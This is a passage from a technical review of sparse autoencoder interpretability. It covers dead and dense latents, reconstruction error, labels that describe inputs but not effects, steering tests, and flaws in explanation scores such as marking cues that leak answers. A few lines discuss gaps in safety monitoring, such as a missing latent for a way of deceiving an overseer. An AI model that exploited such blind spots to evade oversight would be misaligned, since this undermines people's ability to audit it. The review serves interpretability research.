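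Reports from 2026 describe dead latents as a minor problem. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released SAEs for seven Qwen models and describes the number of dead latents as negligible in almost all of them, but its account of training doesn't give a percentage or say how long a latent had to stay inactive to count as dead. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead over the last 10 million activations at any recorded checkpoint. These dictionaries have at most about 128,000 latents, far fewer than the 2024 ones. Dead latents become more common as dictionaries get wider, so these results don't show that a dictionary with tens of millions of latents would have as small a share of dead ones.

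Even a dictionary without dead latents covers a limited number of concepts. Templeton and colleagues compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appear in text with whether the Claude dictionaries had a latent for them. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary does cover some safety topics, with latents for developing biological weapons and for hiding one's strength. A particular pathogen or way of deceiving an overseer is more likely to be missing, as many London boroughs were.

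These coverage estimates rely on labels. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept. A bad label would make a working latent look missing, so actual coverage may be somewhat higher. It is also unclear whether a concept must be frequent in the SAE's training text or in the model's to get a latent, because the two were very similar. If it is the SAE's, training an SAE on more text about a subject should improve its coverage of that subject.

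### Labels from a handful of examples

A latent that never fires in the corpus gets no label, so a search by label can't find it. A rare latent is more likely to mislead. Unless the pipeline requires a minimum number of excerpts, it labels the latent from only a few, and that label looks like any other.

Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10 million on average, and its firings are independent. In a corpus of $N$ tokens, it is expected to fire $N/10^7$ times, and the chance that it never fires is $e^{-N/10^7}$.

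| Corpus, in tokens | Expected firings | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 30 million | 3 | 5% |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 400 million | 40 | practically zero |

A latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of counting as dead under the standard 10-million-token window. A corpus of 30 million tokens should supply about three excerpts, whereas Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40. If the explainer uses all three, none remain to test the label. If the latent fires equally often on two unrelated things, there is a 25% chance that all three excerpts show the same one. Firings also tend to cluster, so all three might come from a single document, and the label may then describe that document's topic.

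Most live latents are probably not this rare. In the largest Claude dictionary, fewer than 300 of the 12 million live latents fired on an average token, which is an average of at most 250 firings per latent in 10 million tokens. But frequent latents produce a disproportionate share of those firings, so many others must fire far less often than the average. Tian and colleagues had to leave such latents out of their sensitivity tests.

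Researchers measured the dead shares above during or at the end of SAE training, so the figures don't show whether the same latents would stay silent on deployment text or after fine-tuning changes the model's activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, "dead" latents occasionally fired outside the window, but that evidence comes only from synthetic data. This is worth checking because SAE training conditions differ from deployment. The training text for the Claude SAEs contained no conversations in the format that users see. The Qwen Team trained nearly all its SAEs on base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, and filtered out extremely large activations, which often occur on the first token of a text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because they are closer to what people deploy, but its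 training text still comes from the web.

Live latents can respond to kinds of input absent from the SAE's training data. Several Claude latents fired on conversations in the missing format, and some fired on images although the SAE was trained only on text. To learn whether unlabelled latents do the same, an operator can run the SAE on a large sample of deployment text and list every unlabelled latent that fires.

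### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

A *dense* latent fires on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) sets the threshold at 10%. Such latents looked like a training failure because an SAE is supposed to be sparse, and some researchers added a penalty to the loss to remove them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from SAE training or from the model itself. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's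 activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others fire on content words such as nouns and verbs, raise or lower the chance that the next token starts with a particular letter, or affect how certain the model is about its next token. Position and certainty matter for every token, so it makes sense for a model to represent them all the time.

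The experiment is good evidence that the model's activations contain something dense, but it does not show that each dense latent has its own meaning. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of these latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features and others are mixtures of the dense signals the model actually uses. SAE training gives little reward for separating signals that are nearly always present together.

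Even a dense latent with a clear function rarely suits a one-line label. If a latent fires on a share $d$ of tokens and what the label describes is present on a share $p$, the label's precision is at most $p/d$. For a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, a label for something present on 1% of them has a precision of at most 3.3%. A broad label such as "most words" might be precise, but it would give the user almost no information. The radiology model in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) has a latent that fires on 99.3% of samples. Its label had an F1 score of 0.40, whereas predicting that the latent always fires would score above 0.99 on randomly drawn samples. For such a latent, the useful information is in how strongly it fires.

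Some dense latents seem to change meaning from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues had a language model label latent 7541 in layer 12 from five excerpts at a time. When all five came from one text, the labels were specific, such as a book series, a rock band or childhood trauma. When they came from different texts, the labels were vaguer, such as lists of related items. Sun and colleagues also steered continuations of a text towards this latent or its opposite, and a judge compared the results with excerpts on which each had fired. The judge called 4% of cases unclear when the excerpts came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. The latent may mark whichever topic is currently active, which would make any label that names a topic wrong for most texts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that it represents one abstract property that is hard to put into words.

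### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even if every latent were live and correctly labelled, the latents would not account for the whole activation. No latent represents the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, which could make up as much as 35% of the activation variance for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs.

The share of variance an SAE explains doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model. Gao and colleagues measured this effect by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

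Variance explained can overstate an SAE's coverage just as much. In many models, a few huge values make the activations vary mostly along a single direction. If 99% of the variance lies along that direction and the SAE rebuilds that part perfectly but misses 30% of everything else, the SAE still explains 99.7% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in SAEs they trained on Qwen 2.5 7B, which explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed 12 to 33% of that variance. They trained these SAEs on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the numbers may not carry over to larger releases. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 3, the unexplained share of variance outside the main direction was about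 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

Handling the main direction separately reduced the remaining error by a third in the Qwen model but by less than 5% in the others. Larger dictionaries also reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their results much better when it included an error that no number of latents would remove. That error may be noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't express. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work showing that a linear function of the activations can predict much of the error, so at least part of it isn't random.

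*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives another, theoretical reason for gaps. It argues that SAEs generally fail to recover a model's true features unless these are so sparse that they almost never occur together. In one example, three features have directions spread evenly around a circle and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The directions partly cancel, so the activation vector is the same as 0.4 of the first plus 0.2 of the second. The SAE solution in the paper sets the first latent to 0.3 and the others to zero, so the second feature is missing from the latents even though the vector contains evidence of it.

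In another example, two features with opposite directions have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE gives the first a strength of 0.2, omits the second, and still reconstructs the vector perfectly. A reconstruction error of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents include every feature. However, this example is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the vector contains only the difference of 0.2, so the model's later layers couldn't recover the two original strengths from it either.

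Tools for inspecting a model usually list the latents that fire on a token, with their labels. Every latent on the list contributes to $\hat{x}$, so the list can look equally complete whether the SAE missed 5% of the activation or 35%. The tools can easily compute the size of $e$ for each token and display it next to the labels. A large value would show that something is missing, but not what.

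## Labels that describe what triggers a latent but not what it does

The faults described so far concern when a latent fires. Steering relies on Claim 4, that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour as its label suggests. Explainers usually see only the text that activates a latent, so a label can describe that text accurately and still mislead about what changing the latent does.

### Three questions about one latent

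A user can ask which inputs activate a latent, which outputs it promotes, and whether the model needs it for some behaviour. The inputs that activate it depend on its encoder row and the outputs it promotes depend on its decoder column, so a label that describes the inputs may not describe the outputs.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". A label naming that word would correctly describe what triggers the latent. But amplifying the latent made the model write as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write "primary" itself. At a medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher, and at a high strength it mostly repeated "school". The label is therefore wrong as a description of the output. It may also mislead readers about whether the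 model needs the latent. If other latents carry the same information, the model could still write "school" after "primary" with this latent removed.

Conversely, a latent in layer 22 promotes "hair", but none of the tokens that activated it most strongly was a form of that word. When steered with this latent at a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a higher strength it repeated the word "hair".

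Labeling such a latent by its output can lower its detection score. In the audit of 50 labels, the expert's label for latent 11, about an upcoming word related to applications, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Both labels could be true, because one describes the latent's output and the other its input, but detection tests only how well a label predicts which inputs activate the latent. To use the expert's label, the scorer has to work out from an excerpt where a word about applications was likely to come next, even if the model being studied gave such a word a low probability or the text continued differently.

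Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are better described by their outputs than by what activates them, and say that all the automated methods mislabelled these. Delphi does not use the tokens a latent promotes. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could steer the model to see a latent's effect, but it rarely did, because the information it gained from steering did not raise its detection or fuzzing score.

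### Ways to measure an effect

The cheapest method needs no text at all. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can make the same comparison with a latent's decoder direction $d_i$:

$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i),$$

where $W_U$ holds the output vectors and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The tokens with the highest values in $w$ are the ones the latent promotes most directly. Leaving out the rescaling, suppose $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$, the output vector for "war" is $(2, 1)$ and the one for "peace" is $(-1, 0)$. The dot products are 2.0 and −0.6, so the latent promotes "war" and suppresses "peace".

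This calculation, often called the *logit lens*, skips every layer between the latent and the output. Those layers can change or cancel what the latent contributes, especially if it sits early in the model. Intervening on the latent while the model runs includes their effects. *Ablation* removes the latent's contribution by replacing the activation vector $x$ with $x - h_i d_i$, and the resulting change shows whether the model depends on the latent in that context. *Steering* adds to the contribution to test whether the latent can produce an effect.

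*Intervention scoring*, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, turns steering into a test of a label. The model writes a few tokens with the latent amplified and a few without. A scorer then reads each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and computes how probable the label is as the missing words. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})].$$

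If the label's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, the score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A strong enough push makes almost any latent easy to describe, because the model then repeats the same few tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of the push for each latent so that it changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount.

For each latent, the experiment used 40 prompts of up to 64 tokens, each cut off at the first token on which the latent fired. The explainer used ten of these prompts to write a label, based on the tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention. The other 30 were used to score the label. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these output labels scored higher than both labels shuffled between latents and labels for an SAE with random weights.

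Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such latent makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its input label scored only 0.6 on detection. A latent can therefore score low because its label describes its inputs when its effect is easier to describe. However, the fuzzing score measures the quality of an input label and the intervention score measures the quality of a separate output label, so comparing them doesn't show how well an ordinary input label predicts an effect.

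### Labels written from outputs

That question predates SAE latents. In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied the formal tests described in the first section to OpenAI's neuron labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, writing that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts their labels named.

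Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels for SAE latents and neurons describe both what activates them and how they affect the model's output. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model under study wrote one set of texts with the latent amplified and two more sets, each with a different random latent amplified. A judge read the label and chose the set that matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

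They compared ordinary labels with two kinds of output label. One came from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens under the logit lens. The other came from the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the latent on 32 random prompts. They sampled 40 latents per layer from each SAE, for a total of 4,160 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 Small. Ordinary labels did better on the input test and output labels did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points.

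Understanding a latent can require knowing both what triggers it and what it does. For example, one latent fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war, which suggests that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had read only the input label would expect steering with this latent to produce more talk of business, but it might produce text about battles instead.

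Output labels can also help find inputs that activate some of the "dead" latents described in the previous section. Those latents have no activating excerpts, but an output label can be derived from their decoder direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions of promoted tokens to find inputs that activated Gemma latents for which nobody had found any.

### Choosing latents that steer

Arad and colleagues developed two scores to find latents suited to steering. Both start from the 20 tokens that a latent promotes most under the logit lens. The *input score* is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20. The *output score* measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to produce them. It uses a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and takes the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $V$ and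 probability $p$. The score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

caused by the intervention. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent scored 0 and 0.81.

In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and almost no output score. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and latents in between scored low on both.

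Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 excluded about 60% of latents. For the rest, steered texts contained about 0.4 more of the promoted tokens on average. This result is partly circular, because the score and the outcome are both based on the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

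| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which fits a comparison with AxBench's original figures. But compared with their own unfiltered results, the filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude the latents that failed, so filtering doesn't help a user whose concept has only a failing latent. Even with the filter, prompting the model worked about twice as well.

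Choosing latents by how closely their firing tracks a behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this with several steering methods and tasks and found that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Some lower-scoring latents worked about as well if their directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour, which feature splitting could explain.

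Even latents that measurably affect a model's predictions may be hard to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept only latents that had such an effect and that fired more often on task prompts than on neutral ones. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of these latents in layer 20 needed stronger steering than the maximum tried, compared with 46% in layer 36. A latent in a late layer can therefore need impractically strong steering, even though late layers may contain more latents with a readable output, as Arad and colleagues found.

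### Whether better-labelled SAEs steer better

If labels were a good guide to effects, SAEs with higher explanation scores should be better for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, with about 16,000 latents in each SAE. Each SAE's explanation score was its SAEBench average over 1,000 latents. For steering, they amplified 100 labelled latents from each SAE, one at a time, and used the AxBench ratings to judge whether the model's answers contained the concept in the label.

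Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings of SAEs by explanation score and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This statistic is the share of SAE pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation among those with 160 or more active latents per token.

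Before any selection, each model's average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Input labels were therefore a poor guide to what steering would achieve, although the score is a harmonic mean, so it is also low when a latent produces the right concept in broken sentences.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40, and the correlation with explanation scores fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over the unselected latents. The new averages are 13 to 41% higher than those obtained with the output score. Some of this gain may come from trying several groups of latents for each SAE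 and keeping the group that steered best.

These correlations compare whole SAEs. They are a good reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its explanation score, but they don't measure whether latents with clearer labels steer better than others in the same SAE.

### Whether the model needs the latent

A latent that has an effect when amplified may still be unnecessary in ordinary use. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted latents' effects from weights and checked the predictions by ablation. They first looked for latents that promote a coherent group of tokens, meaning that the ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and close together in the model's representation, and that the latent's effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions. These shares depend on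 thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection, but a blinded language model's classifications largely matched theirs.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of latents with a readable output was near zero in the first layers and above 50% in the last. Comparing encoder weights with the model's input vectors for each token showed the reverse pattern, with many coherent latents in the first layers and hardly any after the first third of the layers. An early latent can therefore have a clear trigger but no readable output.

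Liu and Deng then removed 100 coherent latents per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the prompt where it fired most strongly. They paired each with a latent of similar size that fired at the same position but had no coherent token group. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing the coherent latent changed the score of its associated token more than removing the other latent did. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latent and 0.02 to 0.13 for the other. Promoted tokens therefore predict a real effect when they form a clear group. The other latents may still have an effect, because a latent can also change which earlier words the next layer attends to, and a list of tokens would not reveal this.

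Latents that respond to one word are the simplest to check. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such latents in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of these layers, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than removing comparable latents did.

Cho and colleagues call this evidence of necessity, but the effects were often small. In the last quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers, with Google DeepMind's SAEs, the average drop was 0.26, which lowers the word's odds against an unaffected word by about 23%. In the first quarter, the drop was 0.02, or about 2%. These numbers are much lower than Liu and Deng's, probably in part because Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a latent fired instead of using its strongest prompt. As with precision, results from a latent's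 strongest firings may not apply to its weaker ones.

They also checked whether the word roughly kept its rank among the model's possible tokens, meaning that the rank at most doubled. It did for 96 to 98% of latents in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, compared with 62 to 71% in the SAEs on Gemma 2. Cho and colleagues conclude that the LlamaScope latents are redundant, since other latents make up for the loss. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the difference may come partly from the models. Their comparison of two kinds of SAE on a single model, Gemma 3 1B, is more convincing. The figure was 91% with one and 68% with the other, so how much a latent matters can depend on its SAE, even when the label and the model are the same.

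None of these measurements shows that the model fails at a task without the latent. The first-letter experiments came closer to showing this, and the label "short" there omitted a function the model needed. In the LlamaScope case, a correct label could suggest that the model depends on the latent when it hardly does. Holding a safety-labelled latent at a fixed value does not guarantee the behaviour that the label names.

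### Whether combined evidence fixes the label

One possible fix is to give the explainer model both the text that activates a latent and the tokens the latent promotes. This takes little extra compute, since the logit lens finds the promoted tokens with a single matrix multiplication per latent. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, combined labels for Gemma 2 beat the next best single method by 6 to 10% on both the input and the output side. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label latents of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B from both their activating contexts and their effects on token scores.

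This should repair many labels like the ones for latent 11 and the "war" latent, where the latent's effect is missing from the label but easy to read from the weights. It helps less when the promoted tokens don't form a clear group, which is true of about three quarters of Gemma 2 latents by Liu and Deng's strict criterion. The output test is also lenient, because the judge only has to distinguish a latent's texts from those of two random latents. A label that names roughly the right subject can therefore pass.

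How the two halves of a label are combined also affects its quality. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got good results by giving the explainer both kinds of evidence, or by placing the separate labels side by side. Results were consistently worse when they asked a language model to summarise the separate labels as one. A pipeline that keeps whichever label scores highest on detection may discard the output half, as the scores for latent 11 suggest. It is safer to store the two halves separately and test each against its own kind of evidence.

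Zhuo and colleagues used their labels to find themes in a model that routes each token to a few of 128 subnetworks called experts. They read the labels of up to 2,000 latents per expert and found, for instance, that one expert deals mainly with Java code. Errors in individual labels matter little when thousands of them share a theme, but someone who steers with a single latent relies on one label being right. Finding out whether the model would behave differently without that latent requires ablating it and measuring the behaviour in question, because neither activating text nor promoted tokens can show this.

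## What a high explanation score shows

Claim 5 is that a label with a high explanation score can be trusted. The earlier results on sensitivity and steering already count against this claim, but the score should still pass three simpler checks. It should be lower for a model that has learned nothing, drop sharply when a wrong label replaces the original, and stay about the same across repeated tests.

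### Models that have learned nothing

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers, so it has no concepts to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on untrained models and labelled the latents in the usual way. They used models from Pythia, an open family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

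| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Untrained | Random, as they were before training | Random, one fixed vector per token |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, one fixed vector per token |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Learned |
| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token occurs |

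Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model tested, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions scored relatively worse for the smallest model. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The score is therefore least informative for the larger models, which are closer to the ones people want to monitor and audit.

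Latents in the random models explain this result because they can fire on a word regardless of its meaning. One latent in layer 4 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "papers", whether the text is about sandpaper, student essays or a driver's documents. Another, in layer 12, fires on "trainers" in text about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. A random network can produce such latents because it gives the same token a similar vector every time. In the control, where tokens have no consistent vector, the scores fall to chance.

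A short derivation shows why random weights don't destroy this structure. Suppose the input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the things present, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The output is again a sparse sum of directions, with $WD$ in place of $D$, so an SAE can look for the new directions as it did for the old ones. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found that data of this kind still looked sparse after passing through a small random network with a ReLU, which even seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the effect in language models comes from structure already in the text and how much the network adds.

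One reply is that the SAE has made no mistake. A random network performs a simple computation that preserves or amplifies the sparse structure of its input, and Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might describe this computation faithfully. The label "the word 'papers'" would satisfy claims 1 and 2 for the layer 4 latent, and someone who wanted to find that word could use it. The high score is then correct as a description of text, but it doesn't support the inference that the model has learned the concept. An auditor makes that inference when a latent labelled "deception" fires and they report that the model represented deception.

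Heap and colleagues tried to measure the difference with the *entropy* of the tokens on which a latent fires. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest excerpts, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, and latents that fired on many different tokens usually had poor scores. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high score, the combination a learned concept should produce. But low entropy doesn't prove that a latent is uninteresting, since a trained model may well have learned something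 about a single word.

The result is based on average scores for a small sample of latents from each SAE, on one family of models. It may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because words are sparse and already carry meaning, whereas a chess concept such as a fork may not appear as a rare item in the input.

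### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite experiment, using a trained language model but making part of the SAE random. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with about 74,000 latents. In one version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In the third, the encoder rows stayed random, and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

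GPT-4o mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the excerpts that most strongly activated the latent. To score the label, the model then used it to judge which of 100 new excerpts activated the latent, as half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The table gives results on other common tests for the same type of SAE. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a known concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

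| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. In their summary, they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did well on each test, so the baseline figure for probing (0.69) comes from the frozen decoder and the one for editing (0.73) from the soft-frozen decoder. In their significance tests across models and layers, the trained SAE explained more variance in all 30 comparisons and did better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. They compared label scores in a single run, with 200 latents per SAE.

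The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent being able to reach a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$, but that figure is for an exact match. A latent with random starting direction $r$ can still move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Its cosine similarity with $f$ is then 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a concept without matching its direction exactly.

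The frozen encoder is a better test of labels than the constrained decoders. An ordinary label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. Training could still adjust the encoder freely in both versions with a constrained decoder, so it isn't surprising that their latents remained easy to label. When the encoder rows were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore does respond to whether the SAE has learned when to fire, although many users would consider the scores of that 30% reasonable.

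A high score is fairly good evidence that a latent's firing follows some pattern in text, but much weaker evidence about its decoder direction. This fits steering results, in which labels written from activating text often failed to predict a latent's effect.

### Scoring without reading the label

An explanation score should at least depend on the label, whatever the latent represents. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) finds that in the fuzzing tests Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 Small, the way the software cuts excerpts and marks tokens gives away most of the answers.

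The activating excerpts are windows of 17 tokens, cut so that the middle (ninth) token has the strongest activation. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, so it nearly always marks the ninth. For excerpts where the latent is inactive, it chooses which tokens to mark with a random number generator that it resets to the same seed each time. For a given latent, the marks therefore fall in the same places in every such excerpt, and rarely on the ninth token.

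Here is an invented test for the label "ports and boats", with each word counted as one token and the marked words in bold.

| Excerpt | Ninth word | Marks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the storm had passed and by morning the **harbour** was full of small **boats** with torn sails | marked | 2 | yes |
| she **paid** the bill and **asked** whether the shop could send **the** lamp to **her** new address | not marked | 4 | no |
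| most **of** the votes came **from** towns in the north where **few** people own **a** car today | not marked | 4 | no |

A scorer can get all three right by understanding the label or by answering yes whenever the ninth word is marked. The second method ignores the label, so it would do equally well if the label were "types of cheese".

Chen applied the rule to 1,001 stored runs covering 500 randomly chosen latents. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. The number of marks also distinguishes silent excerpts from activating ones, and a rule that used only this number scored 0.969. The software puts an average of 3.6 marks on silent excerpts and 1.9 on activating ones. Silent excerpts get more because the software sets their number of marks by counting every active token, including tokens too weakly active to be marked in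 an activating excerpt.

Neuronpedia stores the excerpts and the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. The reconstruction could be wrong about where the marks fell in the silent excerpts. If they fell at random, about 21% of those excerpts (3.6 out of 17) would have a mark on the ninth token, and the ninth-token rule would score 0.880. That is still above the language models' average, but the rule would beat them on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is consistent with chance. The rule based on the number of marks is stronger evidence because it avoids this problem, since the count follows from the stored activations.

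The cues differ between pipelines. Items that Chen built with the current version of Delphi always had a mark on one particular token of a silent excerpt, which had a mark in only 4.3% of activating ones. A rule that checks this token scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.957) = 0.978.$$

A rule that reads only the marks can score at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$. Here TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference, over all sets of mark patterns, between how often a set occurs in activating excerpts and how often it occurs in silent ones. If the marks follow the same distribution in both, TV is zero and every such rule scores 0.5. Chen therefore proposed drawing the marks for silent excerpts from those of activating ones, but did not build or test such items. Detection tests don't have this problem because they show excerpts without marks.

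Chen also found that in Delphi, 10 of the 50 activating test excerpts for each latent were among those the explainer had used to write the label. Delphi is meant to keep the two sets separate, and the overlap may inflate the scores of labels that fit only the excerpts they came from.

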